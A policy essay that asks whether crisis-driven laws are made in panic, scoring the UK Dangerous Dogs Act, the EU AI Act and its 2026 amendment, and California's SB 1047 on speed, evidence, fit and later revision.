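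Additions to a law are ambiguous too, as the history of steamboat regulation shows. Congress first regulated steamboats in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* left about 150 people dead or missing. That act required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats and inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe, but it didn't define "suitable" or "safe". In 1852, only 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people, Congress passed a much better act. It specified which materials boilers could be made of and required boilers to be pressure-tested and pilots and engineers to be licensed. Accidents continued, the worst of them on the overloaded *Sultana* in 1865, and in 1871 Congress set up a central inspection service. The law only ever grew, as the American registration laws did, but in this case the evidence supported each addition because people were still dying.

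### Are laws made after a crisis worse?

A crisis does not necessarily make the law that follows it a product of panic, though the registration laws and the Dangerous Dogs Act both followed terrible attacks. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 1999) offers the best theory for treating a crisis as a mark of panic. People who know little about a risk adopt what others seem to believe, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid becoming unpopular. Each mention also makes the danger easier to recall, and people tend to judge a danger more likely when they can easily recall it, which is known as the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of a bill's merits, since doubters had good reason to stay silent.

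Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised her neighbours in 1978, and that August both the state and President Carter declared emergencies. In 1980 the press reported that a study had found damaged chromosomes in eleven of thirty-six residents. Nobody had yet reviewed the study, and scientists later rejected it. Congress passed the Superfund law the same year, providing $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites across the country.

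Kuran and Sunstein thought the danger at Love Canal was probably slight, and cited follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends. That now looks too confident, because Scott (2008) reported for the radio station WBFO that the state health department's preliminary findings included higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer among former residents. Superfund was also less rushed than it looks. Kuran and Sunstein mention that the federal Environmental Protection Agency was drafting a clean-up law before the publicity began. Counting days from the trigger event would miss this. They also accept that cascades sometimes do good by drawing attention to a neglected risk.

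Romano is harsher, at least about finance, where she calls legislating after a scandal "a formula for poor public policymaking". When Enron collapsed, reformers had proposals ready, some of them decades old. An election was coming, and the businesses and accountants who would normally have argued back had lost their credibility. Romano objects that reformers had designed the proposals for other problems and had little reason to think they would prevent another Enron. Earlier debate over a proposal is therefore evidence against panic only if people examined whether the proposal would prevent the harm that the law is meant to address.

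She also criticises the American securities laws of the 1930s, which followed several years of Senate hearings. In her view the hearings were staged to blame the 1929 crash on fraud. If she is right, the extra time did little good. She also cites research by Stuart Banner, who found that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries Britain and the United States adopted new securities rules only after markets had fallen. If calm years produce hardly any rules, it is hard to test her general claim that rules made after crises are worse. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, disputes the criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley. He admits that the drafting was uneven but thinks the Act improved how companies are run, and that data on whether some provisions were worth their cost did not yet exist.

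Coffee accepts that financial reform comes only after crises, but argues that anyone who waits for a calm moment will get no reform, because the industry wins in calm moments. He concedes that laws passed after crises often contain flaws, but says that legislators usually remove the flaws quickly and that much deregulation is flawed too.

New regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals well beyond finance, a point that Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call commonplace among scholars. They study the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which is strong evidence that a law passed after a crisis need not be a product of panic. The bill had languished in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the Food and Drug Administration's official history. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*,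 writes that most of the arguments were over by 1937 but Congress was still not acting. That year a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed 105 patients, many of them children. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) explains that no law had required the company to test the mixture for toxicity before selling it. The new Act required proof that a drug was safe before its release.

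The deaths sped up the bill, and the FDA's history records that the public outcry also reshaped its drug provisions. The changes fitted the harm almost exactly, since even a simple toxicity test could have exposed the danger. Five years of argument had apparently not produced a rule as strong. In the registration laws and the Dangerous Dogs Act, by contrast, the part that came out of the alarm was the worst part.

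The British evidence is also inconclusive. The Law Society told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad". When the committee asked for examples of fast-tracked laws that had proved redundant or unworkable, the society's witness could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act.

A crisis is therefore a reason to check a law carefully, but it should not itself affect the score. The absence of a crisis shouldn't settle the question either. Kuran and Sunstein say only that a striking event generally starts a cascade, and alarm can also build up slowly. Panic is harder to show in a law with no trigger event, because nobody can point to when it began, and the count of days has to start from the first bill.

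### Safeguards for fast laws

The House of Lords Constitution Committee set out five principles for fast-tracking bills rather than trying to forbid it: Parliament should still be able to scrutinise the bill effectively, the drafting should stay good, affected groups should have a chance to influence the bill, the response should be proportionate and respect basic rights, and policymaking should remain open. Its main practical proposal was that ministers should justify the hurry in the notes published with the bill and in a statement to the House. The government agreed, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). Ministers have not always complied fully. Baroness Laing of Elderslie, a member of the committee, has since complained in the Lords that ministers left two of the committee's questions unanswered when they asked the House to hurry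 a bill.

A bill's length also matters, because legislators can read a two-clause bill properly in an evening but need more time for a long technical one. In 2017 the Lords Constitution Committee worried less than usual about the speed of the bill that let ministers begin Britain's exit from the European Union, because it was short and simple, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords Constitution Committee warns EU withdrawal bill should not set fast-tracking precedent*.

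Other safeguards take effect after a law passes. Romano recommends sunset clauses, under which an emergency law expires unless legislators renew it. She wants outside experts to review the research before they vote, because an agency will rarely recommend giving up its own powers. A sunset clause can fail, as it did with Britain's 1974 anti-terrorism act. The act was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament kept renewing it after short debates, with little information about how it had worked. In 2000, many of its "temporary" provisions moved into a permanent act. Kenneth Baker, the home secretary behind the Dangerous Dogs Act, still thought the annual renewal debate was valuable. For the revision mark, a sunset clause should count against panic only if the reviewers had the evidence and the freedom to let the law expire.

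### Scoring the Dangerous Dogs Act

The table scores the ban on breeds separately from the offence of letting any dog get dangerously out of control.

| Mark | Ban on breeds | Offence for any dog |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of drafting | Present | Partly present |
| Evidentiary basis | Partly present | Partly present |
| Breadth and fit | Present | Absent |
| Later revision | Partly present | Absent |

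Ministers presented the bill 17 days after the attack in Bradford, and it became law 51 days later. Baker told the committee in its 2009 inquiry that if he had missed the summer, the bill would have had to wait for a new session, which might have taken nearly another year. The committee partly agreed, noting that a bill introduced in June could not have passed both Houses by the recess on a normal timetable. But the parliamentary calendar explains only the rush through the Commons, not why Baker went from rejecting a ban to announcing one in three days, so the ban scores "present" for speed. Only the shortened debate affected the other offence.

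On evidence, the ban avoids the worst score because of the London police figures and Baker's meetings with the animal organisations. A stricter scorer could reasonably mark it "present", since Baker held those meetings the day before he announced the policy and never properly answered his own objection about enforcement. For the other offence, the consultation counts against panic, but the untested wording counts towards it.

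Breadth and fit are easier to score. The ban covered gentle dogs because of their looks and did not address most attacks, while the general offence depended on what a dog did.

The sharpest disagreement is over revision. In 1997 Parliament let courts spare banned dogs that posed no danger, which looks like a sensible repair of a hasty law. Baker told the committee that the change had wrecked an act that was working, because owners could now argue in court "endlessly, endlessly and endlessly" about what counted as a pit bull. He had an interest in defending his law, but he could still be right about enforcement. Even if he is, the amendment is evidence against panic, because Parliament narrowed the harshest rule after seeing what it did to owners. It is evidence of panic that Parliament kept the ban itself and that the government later extended it to the XL Bully without good evidence that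 the ban had reduced attacks. In 2014 Parliament closed a real gap by extending the general offence to private property.

The test is based largely on the Dangerous Dogs Act and the registration laws, so their scores do little to show that it works. The 1938 drug law is a better check. Its safety rule looks hurried, but its good score on fit separates it from the breed ban. Hindsight is harder to remove, because anyone scoring an old law knows how it turned out and will find it easier to see carelessness in a law that failed.

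The marks also do not show what legislators were thinking. The timetable would look the same whether the Commons hurried in June 1991 because MPs were frightened, because ministers wanted to avoid a row about dog registration, or for both reasons. The scores cannot show whether the public was right to be afraid, or whether a carefully made law will work.

The test cannot be applied when a legislature ignores a danger and passes no law, although social pressure can cause that inaction too. Kuran and Sunstein describe a college campus where people scorn women who report rape. Fewer women come forward, so the campus looks safer than it is, and the next victim has even less reason to report.

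## Was the EU AI Act made in a panic?

Most of the EU AI Act was not made in a panic. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, spent nearly three years preparing the proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, then took more than three years to settle the text. The exception is the chapter on general-purpose AI models. It was missing from the proposal, legislators wrote most of it in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and nobody carried out an impact assessment of it. The two parts need separate scores because their histories are so different.

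| Mark | Rules for high-risk systems | Chapter on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of drafting | Absent | Partly present |
| Evidentiary basis | Absent | Present |
| Breadth and fit | Partly present | Partly present |
| Later revision | Partly present | Too early to score |

### Six years from expert group to statute

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) describes what followed. The group revised its draft ethics guidelines in response to more than 500 comments and published them in 2019, and over 350 organisations tried out a checklist based on them. In February 2020 the Commission issued a white paper, a document that sets out policy ideas for comment, and more than 1,200 people and organisations replied. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021.

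Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, 962 days after the proposal. The final Act is dated 13 June 2024, 187 days later. The whole process took 1,149 days, against 51 for the Dangerous Dogs Act. Other large EU technology laws are a fairer comparison. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, took about 22 months from proposal to adoption, and the General Data Protection Regulation took about 51 months. The AI Act took nearly 38 months, between the two, so legislators did not rush it by their own standards.

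No attack, death or scandal started the process. In October 2017 the EU's heads of government called for a "sense of urgency" about AI and other new trends, but the Commission took three and a half years to propose a bill. The Commission also worried that Europeans would use too little AI, a concern that lawmakers panicking about a technology would not usually have. Three of the six problems it wanted the law to solve were legal uncertainty for businesses, public mistrust that would slow the technology down, and clashing national rules that would split the European market.

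The bill's main requirements for high-risk systems came from the white paper, so respondents to the 2020 consultation had commented on the same ideas, for the same purpose, before the Commission turned them into a bill. This differs from American financial reform, where Romano complained that politicians attached old proposals to a new crisis.

### What the Commission knew in 2021

The Commission compared five ways of regulating AI, ranging from a voluntary quality label, through separate laws for particular uses, to binding rules for every AI system. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated that regulating all AI would cost companies up to about €3 billion in 2025, compared with €100 million to €500 million for regulating only high-risk systems.

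The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the European Commission, checks the quality of impact assessments. It has no say over policy, but the Commission needs a favourable opinion from it before proposing a law that comes with an impact assessment. The Board met on 16 December 2020, and its first opinion on the AI Act's draft assessment was negative (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). It found that the draft focused on the legal form of the options and contained too little about their content. It also found that the Commission had not properly justified banning the four practices it wanted to ban, or explained how to reliably identify a high-risk system when AI is so complex and changeable. The Board also wanted a fuller account of minority views and of the costs to small companies.

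The Commission sent the Board a revised draft in February 2021, and the Board approved it in March, noting "substantial changes and significant improvements". The published assessment includes a long table of alternatives that the Commission rejected and ten criteria for judging whether a use of AI is high-risk. Officials had applied these criteria to a large pool of AI uses, starting with 132 that an international standards body had collected. The Board clearly made the Commission rewrite its justification. It is harder to tell whether the Commission also changed the rules because of what it learned, which would be stronger evidence of careful lawmaking.

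Despite its length, the assessment contained limited evidence of actual harm. The European Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was "scarce", partly because nobody was collecting it. It cited some real cases, such as a Dutch court's ruling against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, and the British Home Office's decision to drop an algorithm for sorting visa applications. Other claims had very little support. For example, the Commission's evidence that toys and voice assistants could be designed to influence people subliminally was a US government request for information and articles in *Wired* and *The Atlantic*. Manipulation of this kind became one of the banned practices.

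The cost figures were also weak. The Commission assumed that no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would count as high-risk, because the category was meant for exceptional cases. This was a guess, since legislators had not yet settled which uses would be on the list. The Commission also estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop. Even in its favourable opinion, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected that the Commission had neither justified these cost estimates nor given their sources. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission has since conceded that several of the costs could be higher than it estimated.

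These are real faults, and a strict scorer could mark the evidence for the high-risk rules "partly present". But I would not expect a panicking government to behave like this.

The Commission compared alternatives, admitted what it did not know, and redid its work after a reviewer rejected it. By contrast, Kenneth Baker met the animal organisations the day before he announced his ban on pit bulls.

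Some of the bans have a weaker basis than the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed four, and the 2024 Act contains eight. During the negotiations, legislators added bans on predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime, reading emotions at work and in schools, using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Commission had considered and rejected a ban on predictive policing in 2021, because it thought that safeguards would deal with the dangers and that some uses could be beneficial. Legislators disagreed, but did not carry out an impact assessment of their own.

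### The chapter on general-purpose models

EU governments were discussing how the AI Act should treat general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT was released, so the popular story that ChatGPT frightened European legislators into regulating it doesn't quite fit the dates. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, drafted an article on general-purpose systems whose main effect would have been to leave them outside the Act. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed to regulate them instead. On 6 December 2022 the governments agreed on a common position that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, too late to have inspired that position.

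The governments' text was cautious. It left the details to a later measure, which the Commission would write after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

ChatGPT made legislators more ambitious. On 14 June 2023, 196 days after ChatGPT's release, Parliament adopted a position that placed duties directly on the developers of all "foundation models", its name for large models that other companies can build on. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began trilogues, the closed meetings in which the three institutions bargain over a final text. By the autumn the negotiators were working on a scheme with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for codes of conduct instead, and the chapter on general-purpose models was nearly dropped. The negotiators kept the two levels in the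 deal they reached in December.

Under that deal, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong in this group, but its developer can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new Act.

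The Commission publicly justified the computation threshold by saying it would catch the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The negotiators had therefore based the threshold on existing products. Neither they nor anyone else had worked out how much computation makes a model dangerous. Less than six weeks earlier, US officials had chosen a threshold ten times higher for an executive order, partly because they wanted to catch future models rather than current ones. The two governments would probably have chosen closer thresholds if the evidence had supported a particular number.

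A compute threshold is still practical, because developers can estimate the computation before training starts, and universities and small companies that could never afford that much fall below it. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

The threshold had very little public scrutiny before the final talks. It was not in the governments' position of December 2022 or Parliament's of June 2023, so no parliamentary committee had debated it and no consultation had covered it. Members of Parliament could still reject or amend the text after the December deal, but reopening one number would have risked the whole agreement. They approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Parliament and the Council did not assess the impact of this chapter, although a 2016 agreement says they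 should assess their own substantial amendments when they think it appropriate and necessary.

The negotiators did have a reason to hurry, because Parliament faced elections in June 2024. The deadline was less strict than it looked, since a new Parliament can take up its predecessor's unfinished bills. Baker gave a similar reason for hurrying in 1991, when he said the dogs bill had to pass before the summer.

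By 2023 the original proposal was plainly out of date, and it would have been odd for a law about AI to ignore the best-known AI systems in the world. That was a good reason to add a chapter, but a much weaker reason to skip the impact assessment, which the governments themselves had wanted a year earlier. The evidence mark is therefore present, while the speed mark is only partly present because the governments had begun work on the subject long before ChatGPT.

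Some of the missing scrutiny came later. The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published the code in July 2025. This later scrutiny may have made the duties more workable, but it could not change the threshold or the decision to regulate.

### Does the Act cover the right things?

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page summarises. The Act bans the practices in the top level. High-risk systems come next, then limited-risk systems such as chatbots, whose developers mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most AI systems fall into the bottom level and have no new duties.

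The listed high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. AI used as a safety part in a product, such as a surgical robot, counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside safety check. Developers of high-risk systems must meet standards for data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

This design fits the harm better than a breed ban does, because it depends on what a system is for. Parliament had suggested starting from whole sectors, such as transport or the public sector. The European Commission replied that a harmless document-management system in a court would then be in a high-risk sector, while a dangerous system elsewhere might not be covered. Legislators later added an exemption for listed systems that perform only narrow or procedural tasks.

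Critics nonetheless say that the Act covers too much, and they now have some support from the legislators. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says that the original definition of a "safety component" was unclear and risked treating systems as high-risk without good reason. The new definition excludes features that only make a product more convenient or efficient.

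The clearest example of overbreadth in the 2024 Act is the duty it placed on every organisation that develops AI, or uses it in its work, to make sure its staff understood AI well enough. This duty was separate from the rules on high-risk systems, and a small firm that used a chatbot to draft letters had the same basic obligation as a hospital. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that dropping the duty would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of the savings it expected from its amendments.

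Other critics think the Act protects people too little. The scholarly chapter *The European Union's AI Act* finds "good reasons for skepticism" about the law's underlying concepts and structure. One weakness is that developers do much of the checking themselves. For most uses on the high-risk list, the developer decides whether its system meets the requirements, and outside bodies mainly check products and some biometric systems. The developer also decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption for narrow tasks. The Act does not apply to purely military AI.

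Both complaints can be right, because a law can create paperwork for harmless systems while trusting the makers of harmful ones to assess their own compliance. But the burden of the AI Act's overbreadth is mostly money and time, which the Commission put at 4 to 5 per cent of the cost of developing a system. Even if the true figure is several times higher, that burden hardly compares with having a gentle dog put down or spending a lifetime on a public registry.

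Nobody can yet say whether the high-risk rules are symbolic, because companies do not have to follow them until December 2027 at the earliest. The general-purpose chapter is easier to defend against the charge of being too broad, since its heavier duties fall on a few large developers. It still scores "partly present" for breadth because the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

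### Why the EU amended the Act so soon

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act came into force. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

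The amendment moved the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also made several smaller changes and added a ban on AI "nudifier" tools. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. The original bans and the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. The amendment's preamble mentions no change to the 10²⁵ threshold.

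The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires developers to make their systems accurate and robust, but companies need standards to know what tests would satisfy a regulator. Many countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. These problems were real. Small-business groups wanted standards and guidance before the duties began, and Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the delay reasonable.

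However, the problem of late standards is partly a fault in the original law, because legislators in 2024 chose a fixed starting date without knowing whether the standards would be ready. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and adopted those latest dates as fixed starting dates. The duties therefore cannot start early if the standards arrive early, and legislators will face the same choice as in 2026 if the standards are late again.

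Worry about Europe's economy explains much of the rest. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, blamed heavy regulation for holding European companies back. In February 2025 the Commission promised to lighten the regulatory burden across EU law, before it had asked businesses about their experience with the AI Act. Late standards cannot explain why the Commission wanted to drop the staff-training duty, or the requirement that developers register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules.

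The technology industry got some of what it wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the law uses those dates. It also wanted companies to have a one-year grace period before having to mark the output of existing AI systems as AI-generated, but legislators gave them four months. On several other points legislators sided with the critics. They kept a simpler form of registration, and they softened the training duty instead of abolishing it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to guarantee a particular level.

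Coffee's account of financial reform, in which industry weakens a law after the public stops paying attention, therefore fits only partly. The delay came mainly from late standards, and the wish to cut costs for business influenced many of the other changes. The new definition of a safety component is the clearest example of legislators fixing bad drafting. They also found that the Act overlapped with existing rules on machinery, so they moved AI in machines into those rules. The high-risk rules score "partly present" for revision because of repairs like these.

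The amendment looks more like hurried lawmaking than the Act does, though any alarm behind it was about Europe falling behind. It took 231 days from proposal to signature, a fifth of the time the Act took. The European Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, explaining that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept, since the Commission and the legislators disagreed about whether to tie the deadlines to the standards, and each choice was a policy option. The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* similarly argues that the wider package of digital reforms proposed substantive changes without properly assessing their effects. The Commission did consult, and it published a paper estimating the savings, but Niestadt describes the consultations as quite brief.

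The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only bought itself time. She is right that a company with a high-risk system will eventually have to meet much the same requirements as before. But "cosmetic" is a little harsh, because the narrower definition and the new treatment of machinery change which systems the Act covers.

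Consumer and human rights groups make the opposite complaint. Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech said that the proposal would leave people with even less protection against harmful AI, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". They were criticising the Commission's first version, and legislators later reversed or softened some of the changes they disliked most but kept the delay. The delay will have a lasting effect. According to the preamble to the EU regulation, a company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If a company launches software in November 2027 for sorting job applications, it could still be selling it, unchanged and exempt,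 years after the rules take effect.

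## Did California's SB 1047 fit the pattern, and what does its veto show?

SB 1047 was a poor example of panic-driven lawmaking. The speed mark is absent, since Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, published an outline almost a year before the final vote, and six committees examined the bill. The evidence mark is partly present because the case for the bill depended on experts' forecasts, and the breadth mark is partly present because the bill treated a model's size as a sign of danger. Later revision can't be assessed because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which left no law to revise. He agreed with legislators about the danger but disliked the bill's design.

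### From outline to veto

In September 2023 Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 294, an intent bill, which California legislators sometimes use to gather comments before they write the full text. He planned to collect comments through the autumn and return with a finished policy in January, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The outline already included safety testing, liability for developers and checks on the customers of cloud-computing companies. It also used computing power to decide which developers to cover. These ideas had been public for nearly five months when Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024.

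BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the official history, records the votes.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
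| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Each house amended the text five times. The legislature took 204 days from introduction to final vote, four times as long as Parliament took to pass the Dangerous Dogs Act. Newsom vetoed the bill 31 days later, on 29 September. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, denied that anyone was fast-tracking the bill, and the record supports him. There was also no trigger event. The closest was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which had hurt nobody.

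More legislators opposed SB 1047 as it became better known, even though its enforcement was getting weaker. Only one legislator had voted against it before July, so the early votes could be read as an availability cascade in which doubters kept quiet.

The legislature handled the bill more hurriedly at the end than at the beginning. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved major changes on 15 August, the new text appeared on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August, six days before voting. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) in the US Congress welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems". The short time to read the new text matters less because most of the late changes reduced what developers had to do or the penalties they faced.

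### What the final bill required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered some versions made by fine-tuning those models (training them further on additional data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost the developer more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the computation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, except for inflation adjustments.

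The bill would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The definition excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

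Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

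Other duties made it easier for outsiders to check on developers. A developer had to publish its protocol with sensitive parts removed, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees from retaliation if they reported violations to the state or warned it about dangerous models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

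The attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. If a violation caused injury, death or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, a first penalty could reach about $10 million. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of the developer's protocol and whether the developer had followed it.

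### What legislators changed

The first version also covered models trained with less computation if they could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Wiener wanted the law to keep up as training became more efficient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, quotes business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), who complained that nobody could tell what the definition meant in practice. The committee agreed the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which performance tests counted.

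In his May letter, Wiener said he was considering a new definition after meeting academics, startups and open-source developers, who release models for others to download and modify. By mid-June the bill had dropped the similar-performance clause and covered a model only if it cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded the computation threshold. This reassured small companies but made the bill depend more on size and cost, and that dependence later became Newsom's main objection.

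The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows legislators finding and fixing drafting mistakes. For example, a developer could have escaped most of the bill's duties by copying its model to different hardware, because the copy counted as a "derivative". Another clause told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which the committee thought might only require them to try.

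The committee also dropped an exemption for developers who could show, before training a model, that it was safe. CalChamber had called this rule a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model that does not exist. But the change made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to carry out a risk assessment. The committee also required outside audits, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had suggested in the spring. MPs had almost no time for this kind of detailed work in June 1991.

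In July Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, said it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state should require companies to have safety plans without dictating their contents. It wanted courts to hold companies responsible if a bad plan contributed to a disaster. It also asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, along with references to perjury and a rule requiring uniform prices for AI models and computing power.

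Legislators made those three deletions in August. They also limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. The bill then required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury cases, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the agency was removed because of worries about bureaucracy, and the pricing rule because of comments from startups and larger companies. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had reason to present the changes as harmless. The agency's main tasks went to an existing department, overseen by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

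The pricing rule was the kind of unrelated addition that Chilcot described. It was meant to help small companies compete and had little to do with mass casualties. Legislators kept some rules that Anthropic had wanted to remove or relax, including the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The company said the result was roughly halfway between its own version and the original bill.

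### Forecasts and observed harm

The bill's supporters did not claim that AI had already caused a catastrophe. Wiener wrote in May 2024 that even the most powerful models did not have the dangerous abilities he was worried about, that the next generation probably would not either, and that such abilities might never appear. The Assembly privacy committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause critical harm. It also accepted that models trained with 10²⁶ operations might be completely harmless.

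The case for the bill therefore relied on forecasts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The committee also quoted METR, a non-profit that had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR said it was no longer obvious that more capable systems couldn't replicate themselves or cause catastrophic harm. In August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

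There was some evidence of what models could already do. When Wiener introduced the outline bill, his office said that people could prompt some models to write working cyberattack code, and cited a paper in which researchers showed how to use AI to fake messages from constituents to elected officials. These examples support the claim that dangerous abilities were growing, but they are a long way from mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

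These forecasts were better founded than DiIulio's warning about superpredators, which went against the trend in arrests. AI models were becoming more capable, and developers could roughly predict the average improvement from the amount of computation. Wiener justified the 10²⁶ threshold by saying it was beyond any model then trained, so the next generation would need testing. It was also the number in President Biden's executive order. Testing at that point was a sensible precaution, but, as with the EU's threshold, nobody had shown that danger began there.

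The fine-tuning threshold had even less support. The Assembly privacy committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety if someone else did up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations of further training. It noted that OpenAI expected a model's behaviour to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It compared this with 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training, a leaked figure it took from a Twitter post. The committee could not work out a better number, so it let regulators revise the threshold from 2027.

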